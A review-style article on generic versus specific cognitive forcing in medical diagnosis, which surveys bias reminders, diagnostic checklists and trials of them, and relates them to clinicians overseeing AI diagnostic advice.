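# Specific versus generic cognitive forcing in the oversight of AI decisions

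## What cognitive forcing is and how generic and specific forms differ

Cognitive forcing means using a rule, a prompt or a compulsory step to make a person or an AI model check its reasoning before committing to an answer. Emergency physicians developed the idea in the early 2000s to reduce misdiagnosis, and researchers who study how people work with AI have since adopted it. Generic forcing is only a reminder that judgement can go wrong, while specific forcing names something to look for.

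Suppose a hospital doctor must accept or reject an AI system's diagnosis. The patient is short of breath and has a long history of lung disease, and the system has diagnosed a flare-up of that disease. The hospital can display a line of text beside the diagnosis, such as "be careful", "beware of anchoring" or "rule out pulmonary embolism". Anchoring is the tendency to lock on to an early impression and adjust it too little when later information arrives. A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot in the lungs that can cause the same breathlessness. After "be careful", the doctor has to work out both what kind of mistake she might be making and what else might be wrong with the patient. "Beware of anchoring" identifies the kind of mistake, but she must still find the alternative diagnosis herself. "Rule out pulmonary embolism" gives her an alternative diagnosis but does not refer to her reasoning.

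### Biases and the two kinds of thinking

*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) defines "cognitive bias" as the unconscious influences, short-cuts and behaviours that affect our decisions. Doctors cannot do without the short-cuts. Croskerry (2002), in *Achieving Quality in Clinical Decision Making*, estimates that an emergency physician sees about three patients an hour and makes thousands of small decisions in a shift. Nobody calculates probabilities for each of them. When a patient arrives with excruciating flank pain, vomiting and blood in the urine, the doctor thinks of a kidney stone and is usually right. Occasionally the patient has a dissecting aneurysm, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, which can look the same.

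Croskerry's article lists thirty such tendencies. He prefers the term "cognitive dispositions to respond" to "biases", because a disposition is neither a failing nor an error until it leads to a bad outcome. A shortcut that misleads a doctor in one case usually serves her well, so a warning against it can also lead her away from a correct answer, a harm known as overcorrection.

Dual-process theory is the usual explanation of where biases come from. It posits a fast, intuitive system that works by short-cuts and a slow, analytic one. *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning* (Croskerry, 2009) applied the theory to medicine, and *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) follows a diagnosis through the model. If the doctor recognises a pattern in what the patient presents, the fast system produces an answer at once; otherwise she has to reason it out. Repetition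 moves tasks from the slow system to the fast one, which is why an experienced doctor can perform a neurological examination with little conscious attention.

Either process can overrule the other. A doctor who pauses to reflect may reject her first impression, and Ely and colleagues call this an executive override. She may also ignore a well-tested decision rule because she prefers her hunch. Cognitive forcing is meant to prompt an executive override when the doctor sees no need for one. Those moments are dangerous because people grow comfortable with their thoughts and overconfident in them when a case seems familiar.

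Doctors rarely notice their own biases, and *Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) gives several reasons. Many biases act unconsciously. Physicians who accept that bias affects clinical judgement may still think themselves exempt, and the biases that distort our thinking in general also distort our thinking about bias. Awareness alone is not enough to correct a bias, because the doctor must also want to change and know the direction and size of the bias. Even then, she may be unable to give up her conviction.

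"Be careful" is weak by those requirements because it only raises the possibility of error. "Beware of anchoring" adds a direction for the correction, away from the first impression, but not how far to adjust. This may be part of why most bias reminders have failed in trials. The embolism line lets a doctor skip the whole sequence, since she can test for a clot without ever finding out whether she was biased.

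### Croskerry's three levels

The terms "generic" and "specific" come from *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), by the Canadian emergency physician Pat Croskerry. His scheme is based on metacognition, the practice of observing one's own thinking. Clinicians who do this can develop strategies to stop a latent error before it reaches the patient. Croskerry divides these strategies into universal, generic and specific.

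Universal strategies apply to any decision. Clinicians learn how biases arise and which conditions make them more likely, and watch for them in their own thinking. Croskerry and colleagues later mentioned fatigue, lack of sleep and cognitive overload as conditions that training could teach clinicians to recognise. For example, a doctor at the end of a night shift might distrust her quick answers because she is tired.

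A generic strategy is a planning rule that a clinician can apply to different complaints. Croskerry's example is "rule out worst-case scenario", which means considering the diagnoses that would be disastrous to miss. For chest pain, a physician might consider unstable angina, heart attack, aortic dissection, tension pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) and pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The Rheumatologist, a trade magazine for specialists in joint and immune disease, also suggests generic questions, such as what the second most likely diagnosis is and what sort of cognitive error is most likely in the present setting.

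Specific strategies deal with known pitfalls, which are mistakes doctors have made so often in one kind of case that their teachers warn against them. King (2024), in *A Classic Article on Prevention of Diagnostic Error*, gives the example of mistaking a head injury for drunkenness. The matching strategy would be to consider bleeding inside the skull in every confused patient who smells of alcohol. Some specific strategies are fixed sets of tests. The magazine *The Rheumatologist* describes a rapid response team that orders a blood test for heart damage, an electrocardiogram and a chest X-ray for every deteriorating adult with chest pain, whether or not anyone suspects a heart attack. It also describes a rule that needs no test. Gout and septic arthritis (an infected joint) mimic each other, so a doctor who considers one should always consider the other.

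The boundary between generic and specific forcing is not sharp. Croskerry and colleagues describe a range from universal through generic to specific, while *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* uses two categories, strategies for error-prone situations in general and strategies for a particular clinical context. "Rule out worst-case scenario" can fit both. The slogan is generic, but a physician who applies it to chest pain with five diagnoses in mind is working from a specific list, drawn from memory. Croskerry recognized that such a list depends on what she happens to have seen, and that idiosyncratic lists can lead to unnecessary tests.

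### Three kinds of checklist

Ely and colleagues proposed written checklists for diagnosis in place of memorized ones. They followed the example of aviation, where pilots adopted routine checklists after a Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release the elevator locks. They described three kinds of checklist, which they had used in their own practices but had not formally tested.

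The general checklist covers the process of reaching any diagnosis. It begins with the doctor taking a complete patient history herself and ends with a plan for follow-up. In between, she takes a "time out" to ask herself questions that apply whatever the patient's condition, such as whether she was comprehensive, whether she considered the flaws of heuristic thinking, and whether any other bias affected her judgement.

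A differential diagnosis checklist lists the possible causes of one complaint. Ely wrote 46 of them, for complaints such as chest pain, fatigue and dizziness, and revised them over two years in his clinic. The one for sinus tachycardia, a fast heartbeat, lists 29 causes and marks those that doctors must not miss and those they commonly miss. Covering every complaint would take thousands of checklists, so the aim was for a small number to serve 99% of the patients who present a diagnostic challenge.

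One case from the clinic closely resembles the AI example. A 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, heart disease and cancer came in short of breath. Four days earlier, the clinic had treated her for a flare-up of the lung disease and sent her home. This time, treatment cleared her wheezing but not her breathlessness. Ely and the resident went through the breathlessness checklist, which led them to order a blood test for clotting. The result was 13.89 against a normal limit of 0.50, and a scan showed pulmonary emboli. Ely and colleagues advise caution about this case because many other checklist reviews changed nothing and many led to further tests that came back negative.

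A cognitive forcing checklist for a specific disease or injury adds actions and known pitfalls to a list of possible causes. For an ankle injury, the doctor checks for a cold foot or tingling, which suggest damage to blood vessels or nerves, and performs several named physical tests. The pitfalls include missing a Maisonneuve fracture, a break near the knee that accompanies some ankle injuries and that doctors can't find by examining only the ankle.

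A list of diagnoses can counter a bias without mentioning it. Ely and colleagues matched eight biases and related errors to checklist remedies. For anchoring, the checklist prompts doctors to consider diagnoses other than the favoured one. For base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common a disease is, it reminds them how common each cause is in primary care and lists the causes in roughly that order. Ely and colleagues doubted the value of "unfocused attempts to think harder" and suggested that doctors review a checklist during the time-out and record in the notes that they had done so.

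### Two meanings of "specific"

Croskerry uses "specific" to mean tied to a known clinical pitfall. Researchers who test warnings on AI models, or on people who review AI advice, generally use it to mean that a warning mentions one particular bias. The two usages overlap very little. "Beware of anchoring" is specific in the AI sense, but generic at best in Croskerry's scheme, because anchoring can occur with any medical complaint. "Rule out pulmonary embolism" is specific in Croskerry's sense, even though it doesn't mention a bias.

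In the medical trials, a checklist that names and explains five biases counts as "general" because its items apply to every patient. An AI researcher could fairly call the same checklist specific. O'Sullivan and Schofield mix the two senses when they describe their own tool, a set of prompts for use on any case, each chosen "to counteract a specific bias". If one literature finds that specific prompts work better than generic ones, the finding may not apply to the other, because the terms may refer to different things.

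Describing a warning by what it names is safer. A generic warning names nothing specific. A bias list names several biases without indicating which one applies to the case. A named-bias warning names and describes one bias. A content checklist lists what to look for or consider in one kind of case, and need not mention bias.

### Reminders and forcing functions

Warnings also differ in how hard they are to ignore. A forcing function, in the strict sense, is a step that nobody can skip. Ely and colleagues give the example of a cash machine that releases the money only after the customer has removed her card, so she does not leave the card behind. Croskerry and colleagues describe a range of force. The strongest measures make an error impossible, as when a hospital removes concentrated potassium solutions from its wards so that a fatal mix-up cannot happen there. Explicit if-then rules are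 weaker, and encouragement alone is the weakest.

Much of what is called cognitive forcing does not force anything by this standard. Croskerry and colleagues say that a cognitive forcing strategy requires clinicians to internalise the rule and apply it deliberately, so nothing stops a doctor who forgets to do so. This section calls such a rule a reminder, and uses "forcing function" only for a step that blocks progress. The hospital example shows that designers can choose what a warning names independently of how strongly it compels.

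| What the warning names | Reminder | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (generic warning) | A banner beside the AI's diagnosis reads "be careful" | The doctor must record her own diagnosis before she can see the AI's |
| Several biases (bias list) | A card on the desk describes anchoring, availability and premature closure | Prompts aimed at several biases, which the doctor must complete on screen before moving on, as in the tool of O'Sullivan and Schofield |
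| One bias (named-bias warning) | The banner reads "beware of anchoring" and explains the term | The doctor must confirm that she has checked for anchoring before she can accept |
| Case content (content checklist) | A pocket card lists the causes of breathlessness | The doctor must record why she has ruled out pulmonary embolism before she can accept |

The tool in the second row, which uses the mnemonic SLOW, fits that row imperfectly because its users see prompts such as "Sure?" and "Opposite" rather than the names of the biases those prompts target, overconfidence and anchoring.

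Forcing someone to complete a step is harder in diagnosis than at a cash machine. Ely and colleagues point out that thoughts are less tangible than actions, and that it is harder to tell whether someone has completed them. Software can check that a doctor typed a sentence about pulmonary embolism, but not that she seriously considered the possibility. Diagnosis also lacks a natural pause like the moment before take-off, because it can stretch over days or months. Reviewing AI advice is easier in this respect, because the decision to accept or reject it is a single moment at which a designer can add a step.

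### Overreliance, and whom to warn

At that moment, designers worry most about overreliance, which means accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong. "Automation bias" is the older name for the tendency behind it, which is to defer to a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A doctor who accepts correct advice has made no error, and a warning that makes her reject good and bad advice alike replaces overreliance with the error of rejecting correct advice.

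Doctors faced this problem before they had AI advisers. Ely and colleagues observe that a diagnosis gathers "enormous inertia" once somebody has proposed it, and that later physicians may fail to consider anything else. Croskerry and colleagues report that some emergency physicians don't read the nurse's notes until they have assessed the patient, and that doctors who want to form their own impression first can ask colleagues to hold back a diagnosis. An interface turns this habit into a forcing function when it hides the AI's answer until the doctor has entered her own.

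Developers can warn the AI model as well as the person overseeing it, by adding the warning to the model's instructions. Experimenters have tested bias warnings of this kind on language models. In the hospital example, the line about pulmonary embolism could appear on the doctor's screen, where it could inform how she judges the advice. It could also go in the system's instructions, where it may change the advice before she sees it.

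## Trials that taught or reminded clinicians about biases

In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Croskerry proposed teaching his method to clinicians and trainees "to inoculate them against making diagnostic errors". Researchers have since tested that idea with seminars, mnemonics, workshops and on-screen prompts. Most trials found no gain in accuracy. Where accuracy did improve, the training usually included more than awareness of bias, or the test closely resembled the training.

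### From a warning to a corrected answer

According to the *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, a bias warning improves a diagnosis only if the physician knows the common biases, then detects one at work, decides to intervene and applies a remedy, all without becoming paralysed.

When the doctor with the breathless patient reads "beware of anchoring" beside the AI's diagnosis of a lung disease flare-up, she must first notice that the warning applies to this patient, although the case feels like every other flare-up she has treated. She must then recognize that she has anchored on the flare-up. Next, she needs to know an alternative that fits, such as pulmonary embolism, and think of it. Finally, she has to change her answer, or at least order a test for the alternative.

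If she fails at any of these four steps, the original diagnosis stands. If she had a 70% chance of completing each one, she would correct only about 24% of her errors (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows how a doctor can understand a warning well and still gain little from it.

Knowledge of biases is the easiest part to teach, and a questionnaire can measure it. *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing* (Ginsburg, 2025) describes a 30-minute lecture for 14 first-year emergency medicine residents (doctors in specialist training). Five rated their knowledge of cognitive biases as good or extensive before the lecture, and 12 did afterwards. All 14 said they were likely to change how they practised. Ginsburg did not test whether their diagnoses improved.

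### Seminars for medical students

Sherbino, Yip and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Decrease Diagnostic Error*, ran the first experiment to measure diagnosis. They taught cognitive forcing to 56 senior medical students in Canada and tested them on six cases, some similar to the teaching cases and some unfamiliar. Forty-seven students took the test immediately and nine took it two weeks later.

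*Poor evidence on whether teaching cognitive debiasing, or cognitive forcing strategies* (Oliver, Oliver and Body, 2017) critically appraises a study of a seminar for students by Sherbino and his co-authors. On the immediate test, 64% of students looked for a second diagnosis in cases like those they had practised on, and 55% did so in unfamiliar cases. Only 30% and 17%, respectively, recognised an uncommon condition that resembled a common one. Two weeks later, 22% and 11% looked for a second diagnosis, and 0% and 11% recognised the uncommon condition. These later figures come from nine students, so 11% is one person and the apparent decline rests on very few people. Sherbino and his co-authors concluded that students applied and retained the strategies poorly. They had no untrained group, so they could not tell whether the seminar had helped even on the day.

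In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues compared a 90-minute seminar with the same amount of self-directed study. At McMaster University, 145 final-year students attended the seminar and 46 studied on their own. The seminar covered search satisficing, the tendency to stop looking after finding one diagnosis, and availability bias, the tendency to favour a diagnosis because similar cases come easily to mind. Students learned to monitor their own thinking, identify a possible bias and counter it, and they practised on cases. The instructors told them explicitly that both biases could occur in many contexts.

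More than three weeks later, the students took a 48-question examination that included six test cases. Two had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, such as a dislocated fingertip in a hand with a more obvious fracture. Two had an uncommon diagnosis that looked like a common one, such as a lung abscess that could be mistaken for pneumonia. The last two had a single diagnosis, so the researchers could see whether training made students find problems that were not there.

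The training made no significant difference on any of these measures. In the cases with a hidden second diagnosis, 52% of trained students and 48% of untrained students looked for one. Of those who looked, 54% of the trained students and 48% of the untrained students found it. In each group, 45% identified the uncommon conditions. In the single-diagnosis cases, 64% of trained students and 77% of untrained students reported a second diagnosis that did not exist.

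Those last figures suggest that students were willing to search but could not tell which cases called for it, since both groups were at least as ready to search when there was nothing to find as when there was something. A seminar on search satisficing did not help them tell the difference. It did not produce overcorrection either, since the trained students reported somewhat fewer false diagnoses.

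The trial was not randomised. The first eight groups of students to pass through the emergency department received the seminar, and the next three served as controls. In the single-diagnosis cases, 77% of the trained students identified the real problem, compared with 55% of the controls. The trained students may have been stronger to begin with, in which case the two groups' equal results on the other cases would make the seminar look more effective than it was.

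### The SLOW trial

O'Sullivan and Schofield showed their prompts on the screen during the test, which avoided the problem that a student can forget a seminar in three weeks. After each case, participants had to complete a checklist before they could go on.

The name is a reminder to slow down, which O'Sullivan and Schofield expected to counter availability bias, among others. "Sure?" targets overconfidence and hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one knew the answer all along. "Look/Lacking/Link" targets several biases, "Opposite" targets anchoring, and "Worst case scenario" targets search satisficing. The researchers chose each prompt because earlier research had linked it to a reduction in the bias concerned.

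The researchers recruited 300 medical students and professionals from the UK, Ireland and North America, partly through social media. About three-quarters of them dropped out or gave unusable answers, most after only one or two questions. That left 37 people in each group, less than half the planned total of 168. Everyone worked through ten short cases, each built to trigger a bias, while an on-screen timer counted up to create a sense of urgency.

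Participants who used SLOW solved an average of 2.8 cases out of ten, compared with 3.1 for those who did not use it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about one fewer case solved with the tool to about half a case more, which is consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

SLOW users did better on some cases and controls did better on others, but no difference on an individual case was significant. Fourteen SLOW users and nine controls solved a case about search satisficing. Six SLOW users and twelve controls solved a case about the framing effect, the influence of how someone presents a problem. Only one participant, a control, solved the case on base-rate neglect.

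The tool did not reliably slow users down. SLOW users took about 24.5 minutes in total and controls about 22.7, but the difference was not statistically significant. O'Sullivan and Schofield wondered whether people had clicked through the checklist to reach the next case. If so, participants saw the warning but did not necessarily act on it.

The researchers also interviewed 20 students and doctors at an Edinburgh hospital, who talked through the cases aloud, three-quarters of them with the SLOW tool. Those who used it still felt that it made them more thoughtful and more accurate. The recordings show that participants could form a first impression very quickly. One immediately said that a patient with a hidden infection was showing drug-seeking behaviour. These first impressions shaped how participants interpreted the rest of the case, and wrong ones always led to error.

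People rarely changed an answer, though they did so slightly more often with SLOW. Some who kept a wrong diagnosis added precautions to their plan after considering the opposite, which O'Sullivan and Schofield judged safer for the patient. The trial's count of correct answers might miss this benefit. But the interviews are weak evidence for it, because the interviewer knew some participants and thinking aloud may itself slow people's reasoning. The researchers acknowledged that confirmation bias might lead them to explain away the trial result, and they did not recommend the tool for clinical use.

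### Trials with better results

Another mnemonic, TWED, did better at first. Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning (2016), in *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors*, designed it for clinicians who mean to check their reasoning but forget when they are busy. T stands for threats to the patient's life or limb. W stands for the questions "What if I am wrong? What else could it be?" E stands for evidence, and reminds clinicians to check whether there is enough for or against the diagnosis. D stands for dispositional factors, and reminds them to check whether the surroundings or someone's emotions are influencing the decision.

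In *Teaching metacognition in clinical decision-making using a novel mnemonic checklist* (2016), 21 final-year students in Malaysia learned the TWED checklist while 19 others had a tutorial on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity. On a test of five scenarios, the TWED group averaged 18.5 marks and the control group 12.5. The difference is large, although the TWED group was ahead in only three scenarios. The study examined how well students generate possible diagnoses, and TWED's question "What else could it be?" is a direct instruction to generate more, a cue the control group did not have.

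The advantage mostly disappeared in a larger trial with a different test. *Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2017) compared 48 students who had a two-hour tutorial on diagnostic error and the TWED mnemonic with 40 who had no tutorial. The trained students were to use the mnemonic as often as they could during a two-week emergency rotation, and again in the test that followed.

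The test measured how students adjusted a decision when they learned something new. In one question, a man had chest pain after a blow to the chest. A student considering an electrocardiogram learned that the man's lower right chest was tender, then rated how useful the electrocardiogram now seemed. Answers earned marks according to how many of ten emergency physicians had chosen them. The median scores, 18.65 out of 30 with TWED and 18.15 without, did not differ significantly.

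Users of the TWED checklist scored higher than controls in the first half of the test (9.15 versus 8.18) but not in the second (9.58 versus 9.81). Some of them said they had spent too long on the early cases and had to rush the rest. Chew and colleagues concluded that the checklist helped but took time. That is plausible, but they present the results for each half only after an overall comparison that showed no effect, and a benefit that disappears within a 30-minute test would be hard to preserve in an emergency department.

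The strongest favourable evidence comes from practising clinicians. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection* (Jenkins and Youngstrom, 2016) reports a trial of 137 American mental health professionals with an average of 8.6 years' experience. All watched a short online presentation about bipolar disorder in children, which clinicians both miss and overdiagnose. The 56 in the treatment group also learned about cognitive biases and how to avoid them. Everyone then assessed four written cases. The trained clinicians made an average of 1.5 errors, compared with 3.0 for the others.

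That effect is about as large, relative to the spread of scores, as the one in the first TWED trial, but the training covered much more than awareness of bias. It included symptom checklists, a mnemonic for the symptoms more specific to bipolar disorder, and a method for calculating the probability of the diagnosis. The clinicians received a bias list and a content checklist together, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

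The test cases were also similar to the training. One described a depressed 14-year-old girl, and a fully accurate answer had to raise the possibility of past or present mania. The trained clinicians had just learned that failing to ask about mania in depressed children was a common error. Of the trained group, 23% made that error, compared with 69% of the controls.

Another case asked for the probability that a 10-year-old boy had bipolar disorder. The expected answer was about 27%, calculated by starting from a rate of 6% among children at outpatient clinics and multiplying the odds by 2.5 for a relative with the disorder and by 2.3 for a test score. The trained group's average estimate was 34% and the control group's was 46%. A clinician who had learned to calculate the odds could get this right without asking herself whether she was biased.

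The fourth case described a girl with classic symptoms of mania and was not built around a reasoning trap, but training still reduced errors from 82% to 61%. This suggests that part of the benefit came from knowledge of the symptoms. In the boy's case, training lowered clinicians' estimates of the likelihood of bipolar disorder, which is some evidence that it did not just make them suspect the disorder everywhere. Jenkins and Youngstrom tested everyone immediately after the presentations, so the trial did not measure how long the improvement lasted.

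Smith and Slack (2015), in *The effect of cognitive debiasing training among family medicine residents*, tested a workshop that taught residents to recognise biases that lead to misdiagnosis and to practise forcing strategies. Supervising physicians then assessed the residents during real clinic visits. One of four outcomes improved. Agreement between resident and supervisor on the diagnosis, the closest outcome to a measure of accuracy, did not change significantly. The proportion of cases in which the supervisor saw a bias that the resident had missed also did not change significantly (12% before the workshop and 9% after).

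The remaining two outcomes suggest that the workshop taught residents what to do about a bias once they had noticed it, but did not make them reliably better at noticing. Residents recognised their own risk of bias in 43 of 85 assessments (51%) before the workshop and 33 of 58 (57%) afterwards, which was not a significant change. Among those who recognised a risk, the share with an acceptable plan for dealing with it rose from 36 of 43 to all 33.

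### Taking a second look

Researchers can also ask doctors to reconsider a diagnosis without mentioning bias. In Hamilton, Canada, researchers asked 47 medical residents to diagnose 16 written cases quickly, then to reconsider all the evidence and confirm or change each answer. The residents received no instructions on how to reflect. They changed 60 of 745 diagnoses (8%), and the number of fully correct answers rose from 309 to 322. They spent an average of 97 seconds on each case at first and 17 seconds reconsidering it.

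The residents had some sense of where they had gone wrong, because the answers they revised had started out much less accurate than the ones they kept. But they revised only 28 of the 158 completely wrong diagnoses, and those 28 averaged just 0.5 after revision, on a scale where 2 was correct. So most errors went unnoticed, and residents who suspected an error often had no better answer. The half of the residents who could reread the full case during the second look made more revisions than the others but were no more accurate.

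More structured reflection has not clearly solved the problem. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students had to generate alternatives to their first diagnosis. They still kept that diagnosis in 83% of cases, and those who had to generate more alternatives were no more likely to correct a mistake. When students did change their diagnosis, they abandoned a right answer as often as a wrong one. Many could name the correct alternative but still preferred their first impression.

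In *Think Twice*, an experiment with difficult cases, qualified doctors' average accuracy rose slightly, from 0.22 to 0.26, when they returned to a case after a first diagnosis. One group was told to look for evidence against that diagnosis, another for evidence in its favour, and a third for both, while a fourth had no instructions. The four groups did not differ significantly, so in this experiment "consider the opposite", one of the most common pieces of debiasing advice, worked no better than reading the case again.

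### What vignette trials cannot show

Nearly all of these experiments used written cases (vignettes), and most were too small to detect a modest benefit. The 2014 seminar trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a five-point improvement. A hospital might well want an improvement that size if the reminder cost almost nothing.

Students may also be the wrong people to test. Sherbino and colleagues point out that cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt fast, intuitive judgement, and that novices may not have enough experience to judge that way. Novices already tend to work through cases deliberately, so a further demand to reflect may only overload them. Experienced physicians might have more to gain, since some research finds them more prone than novices to fix on a diagnosis suggested early in a case. There is little evidence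 either way. Oliver and colleagues screened 615 papers on emergency medicine and found only two relevant trials, both Sherbino's student studies. Outside their search, the *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* mentions a debiasing tool for reading electrocardiograms, which had no overall effect among residents and cardiology fellows.

The most serious limitation is that the researchers chose which biases the cases were designed to trigger, and in several trials they taught participants about those same biases beforehand. That should have favoured the training, because the cases tested every bias it covered. Nobody knows which biases are most common or do the most damage in practice, as O'Sullivan and Schofield acknowledge, so a real programme could easily warn about the wrong ones. A wrong answer also does not prove that the planted bias caused it. The participant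 may have lacked the medical knowledge to solve the case, and researchers dispute which explanation matters more.

Planted cases also make the harm from false alarms hard to see. All ten cases in the SLOW trial contained a trap, and only the seminar studies deliberately included cases with nothing further to find. Most first impressions on an ordinary ward are right, so a warning has far more opportunities to cause overcorrection there.

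## Trials that compared bias reminders with checklists of diagnoses and findings

To learn whether a bias reminder works better than a content checklist, researchers have to give each to different clinicians and test both groups on the same cases. Some content checklists list possible diagnoses, such as pulmonary embolism, and others list findings to examine, such as the heart's rhythm. A trial that compares a bias reminder with no reminder doesn't show whether different text would have worked better. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) counted only two experiments that compared reminders with content checklists in a brief on diagnostic checklists, and a Dutch group has since added a third. Other trials compare one kind of checklist with a plain instruction to check again.

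### Diagnosis lists against a general checklist

Researchers in Japan gave 188 medical students five written cases, including a heart problem that felt like stomach pain and a rare hernia in a 94-year-old woman. The students wrote down their three most likely diagnoses after a quick reading, and again after using each of two aids. One aid was the general checklist of Ely and colleagues, which includes a time-out and questions about heuristic thinking. The other listed more than thirty possible causes of the patient's complaint and marked those that doctors must not miss and those they often miss. Two groups of students used the aids in opposite orders.

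The two groups are best compared after each had used only one aid. Students who had read the general checklist went from 60% to 62% correct diagnoses, and their scores did not improve significantly. Students who had read the diagnosis list went from 53% to 59%, and their scores improved significantly. The groups then swapped aids. Those who switched to the diagnosis list gained another five points, and those who switched to the general checklist gained one.

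The difference between a six-point gain and a two-point gain is small, and the researchers assigned students to groups by region, not at random. No students reread the cases without an aid, so part of each gain may come from the extra five minutes with each case. The diagnosis lists were also unusually helpful because every list included the correct answer, marked both as a diagnosis not to miss and as one that doctors often miss. On the stomach pain list, only eight of the 34 entries had both marks.

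The diagnosis list helped with the three harder cases, but in the two easier ones students gave fewer correct diagnoses after using it than they had on first reading. The Japanese researchers concluded that intuition may work better in simple cases. Another, simpler explanation is that when most students are already right, a second attempt gives them more chances to change a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

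### Naming biases that the cases were built to cause

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019) considered the differences in the Japanese results very small and inconsistent. They made a similar comparison with qualified doctors in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*. They recruited 40 first-year residents and 21 more experienced cardiology trainees in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands. Each doctor read 20 electrocardiograms (ECGs), with a line or two about the patient. After the doctor wrote down an interpretation, a new screen gave an instruction to check it, and the doctor could then revise the answer.

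Ten of the ECGs contained no deliberate trap. Five showed more than one important problem, so that a doctor prone to search satisficing would stop after finding the first. A 56-year-old with chest pain, for example, had a heart attack and a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The remaining five came with a plausible but wrong suggestion, meant to induce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a diagnosis rather than evidence against it. The note on a 47-year-old man with chest pain mentioned concern about recurrent pericarditis, but his ECG showed a heart attack.

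The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to one of three instructions. The control group saw only a generic warning to check the interpretation carefully and amend it as required. A second group saw a bias list, which contained questions from Ely's general checklist, a question about the worst case, and a question about whether any of five named biases was present, including search satisficing and confirmation bias. The third group saw a content checklist of six features to examine: rate, rhythm, electrical axis, thickening of the heart muscle, signs of poor blood supply, and the intervals between waves.

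Doctors in the bias-list group had studied definitions and examples of all five biases beforehand. All three groups had practised on six ECGs that could induce a bias and had seen the correct answers. The researchers counted every missed or wrong diagnosis as an error.

| Mean errors per ECG | Generic warning | Bias list | Content checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year residents, no trap | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
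| First-year residents, wrong suggestion | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| First-year residents, several problems | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.36 |
| Cardiology trainees, no trap | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Cardiology trainees, wrong suggestion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Cardiology trainees, several problems | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

Neither checklist did significantly better than the generic warning, either on all the ECGs or on those with traps. The first-year residents made somewhat fewer errors with either checklist. With the bias list, they made 23% fewer errors than the control group on ECGs without a trap, 13% fewer on ECGs with several problems, and 5% fewer on ECGs with a wrong suggestion. This pattern does not fit the idea that naming a bias helps people catch it, because the advantage should then have been largest where the named biases were a danger.

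The doctors changed 97 of their 1,220 interpretations (8%) after checking them. The changed answers averaged 1.87 errors before revision and 1.86 after, a net reduction of about one error out of roughly 1,450 in the whole trial. The first-year residents made their changed answers slightly worse and the cardiology trainees made theirs slightly better, but this difference was not significant. Any advantage that residents had with a checklist therefore probably arose by chance, or during the first reading, when they already knew what questions would follow.

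Sibbald and colleagues describe these conditions as a "best case" for naming biases. The researchers built two biases into half of the cases, taught the doctors to recognise both, and reminded them of both by name when they checked their work. People running a real programme would have to guess which biases to name.

The conditions could have been even better. The checklist named five biases, although the traps involved only two, and it did not indicate which one applied to which ECG. The doctors also saw it after every ECG, including the ten without a trap. Sibbald and colleagues call their checklist a relatively blunt instrument and accept that more selective use might work. For instance, a hospital could show a warning about confirmation bias only when a colleague or a computer has already suggested a diagnosis. The trial did not test this kind of warning.

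The ECGs with several problems gave doctors more diagnoses to miss, which could explain the extra errors on them without search satisficing.

### Why an ECG checklist had worked before

The content checklist's failure was more surprising than the bias list's, because Sibbald had already obtained good results with a nearly identical content checklist. *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested 15 cardiology fellows who had been reading ECGs for eight to eleven years. The fellows interpreted 12 difficult ECGs, then reviewed six of them with a simple request to verify their answers and the other six with a checklist of features.

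The fellows corrected 19.2% of their errors when they checked their interpretations against a list of features, compared with 1.8% when they were asked to check without one. With the checklist, they improved 19 interpretations and made four worse. Without it, they improved eight and made seven worse, so the generic request to check led to almost as many bad revisions as good ones.

The fellows always did the unaided check first, and the two sets of ECGs differed, so practice or easier errors might explain part of the gap. Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues (2015), in *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help*, randomised the order. Sixteen cardiology residents corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with the checklist and 0.04 when told only to check silently.

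Eye tracking showed that with the checklist, residents spent 32 seconds checking an ECG instead of 21, and looked again at 65% of its twelve leads (separate views of the heart's activity) instead of 55%. Sibbald and colleagues acknowledge that the extra time alone might account for the benefit, but an experiment on physical examination suggests that access to the evidence matters too. In that experiment, residents used a checklist to review their diagnoses of heart conditions on a simulator. According to a table of trials compiled by AHRQ, their accuracy rose from 46% to 51% when they could gather more information while using the checklist, but did not improve when they went through the same items from memory.

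Sibbald and colleagues suggest that the checklist may have failed in 2019 because the trial was too small and its cases were easier than those in 2013. The cardiology trainees in 2019 made only 0.60 errors per ECG, while the fellows in 2013 had made 1.58, so the trainees had less to correct. But the first-year residents in 2019 made 1.52 errors per ECG and still did not benefit significantly. They may have lacked the knowledge to use the list, since a prompt to check the intervals helps only a doctor who can recognise an abnormal one.

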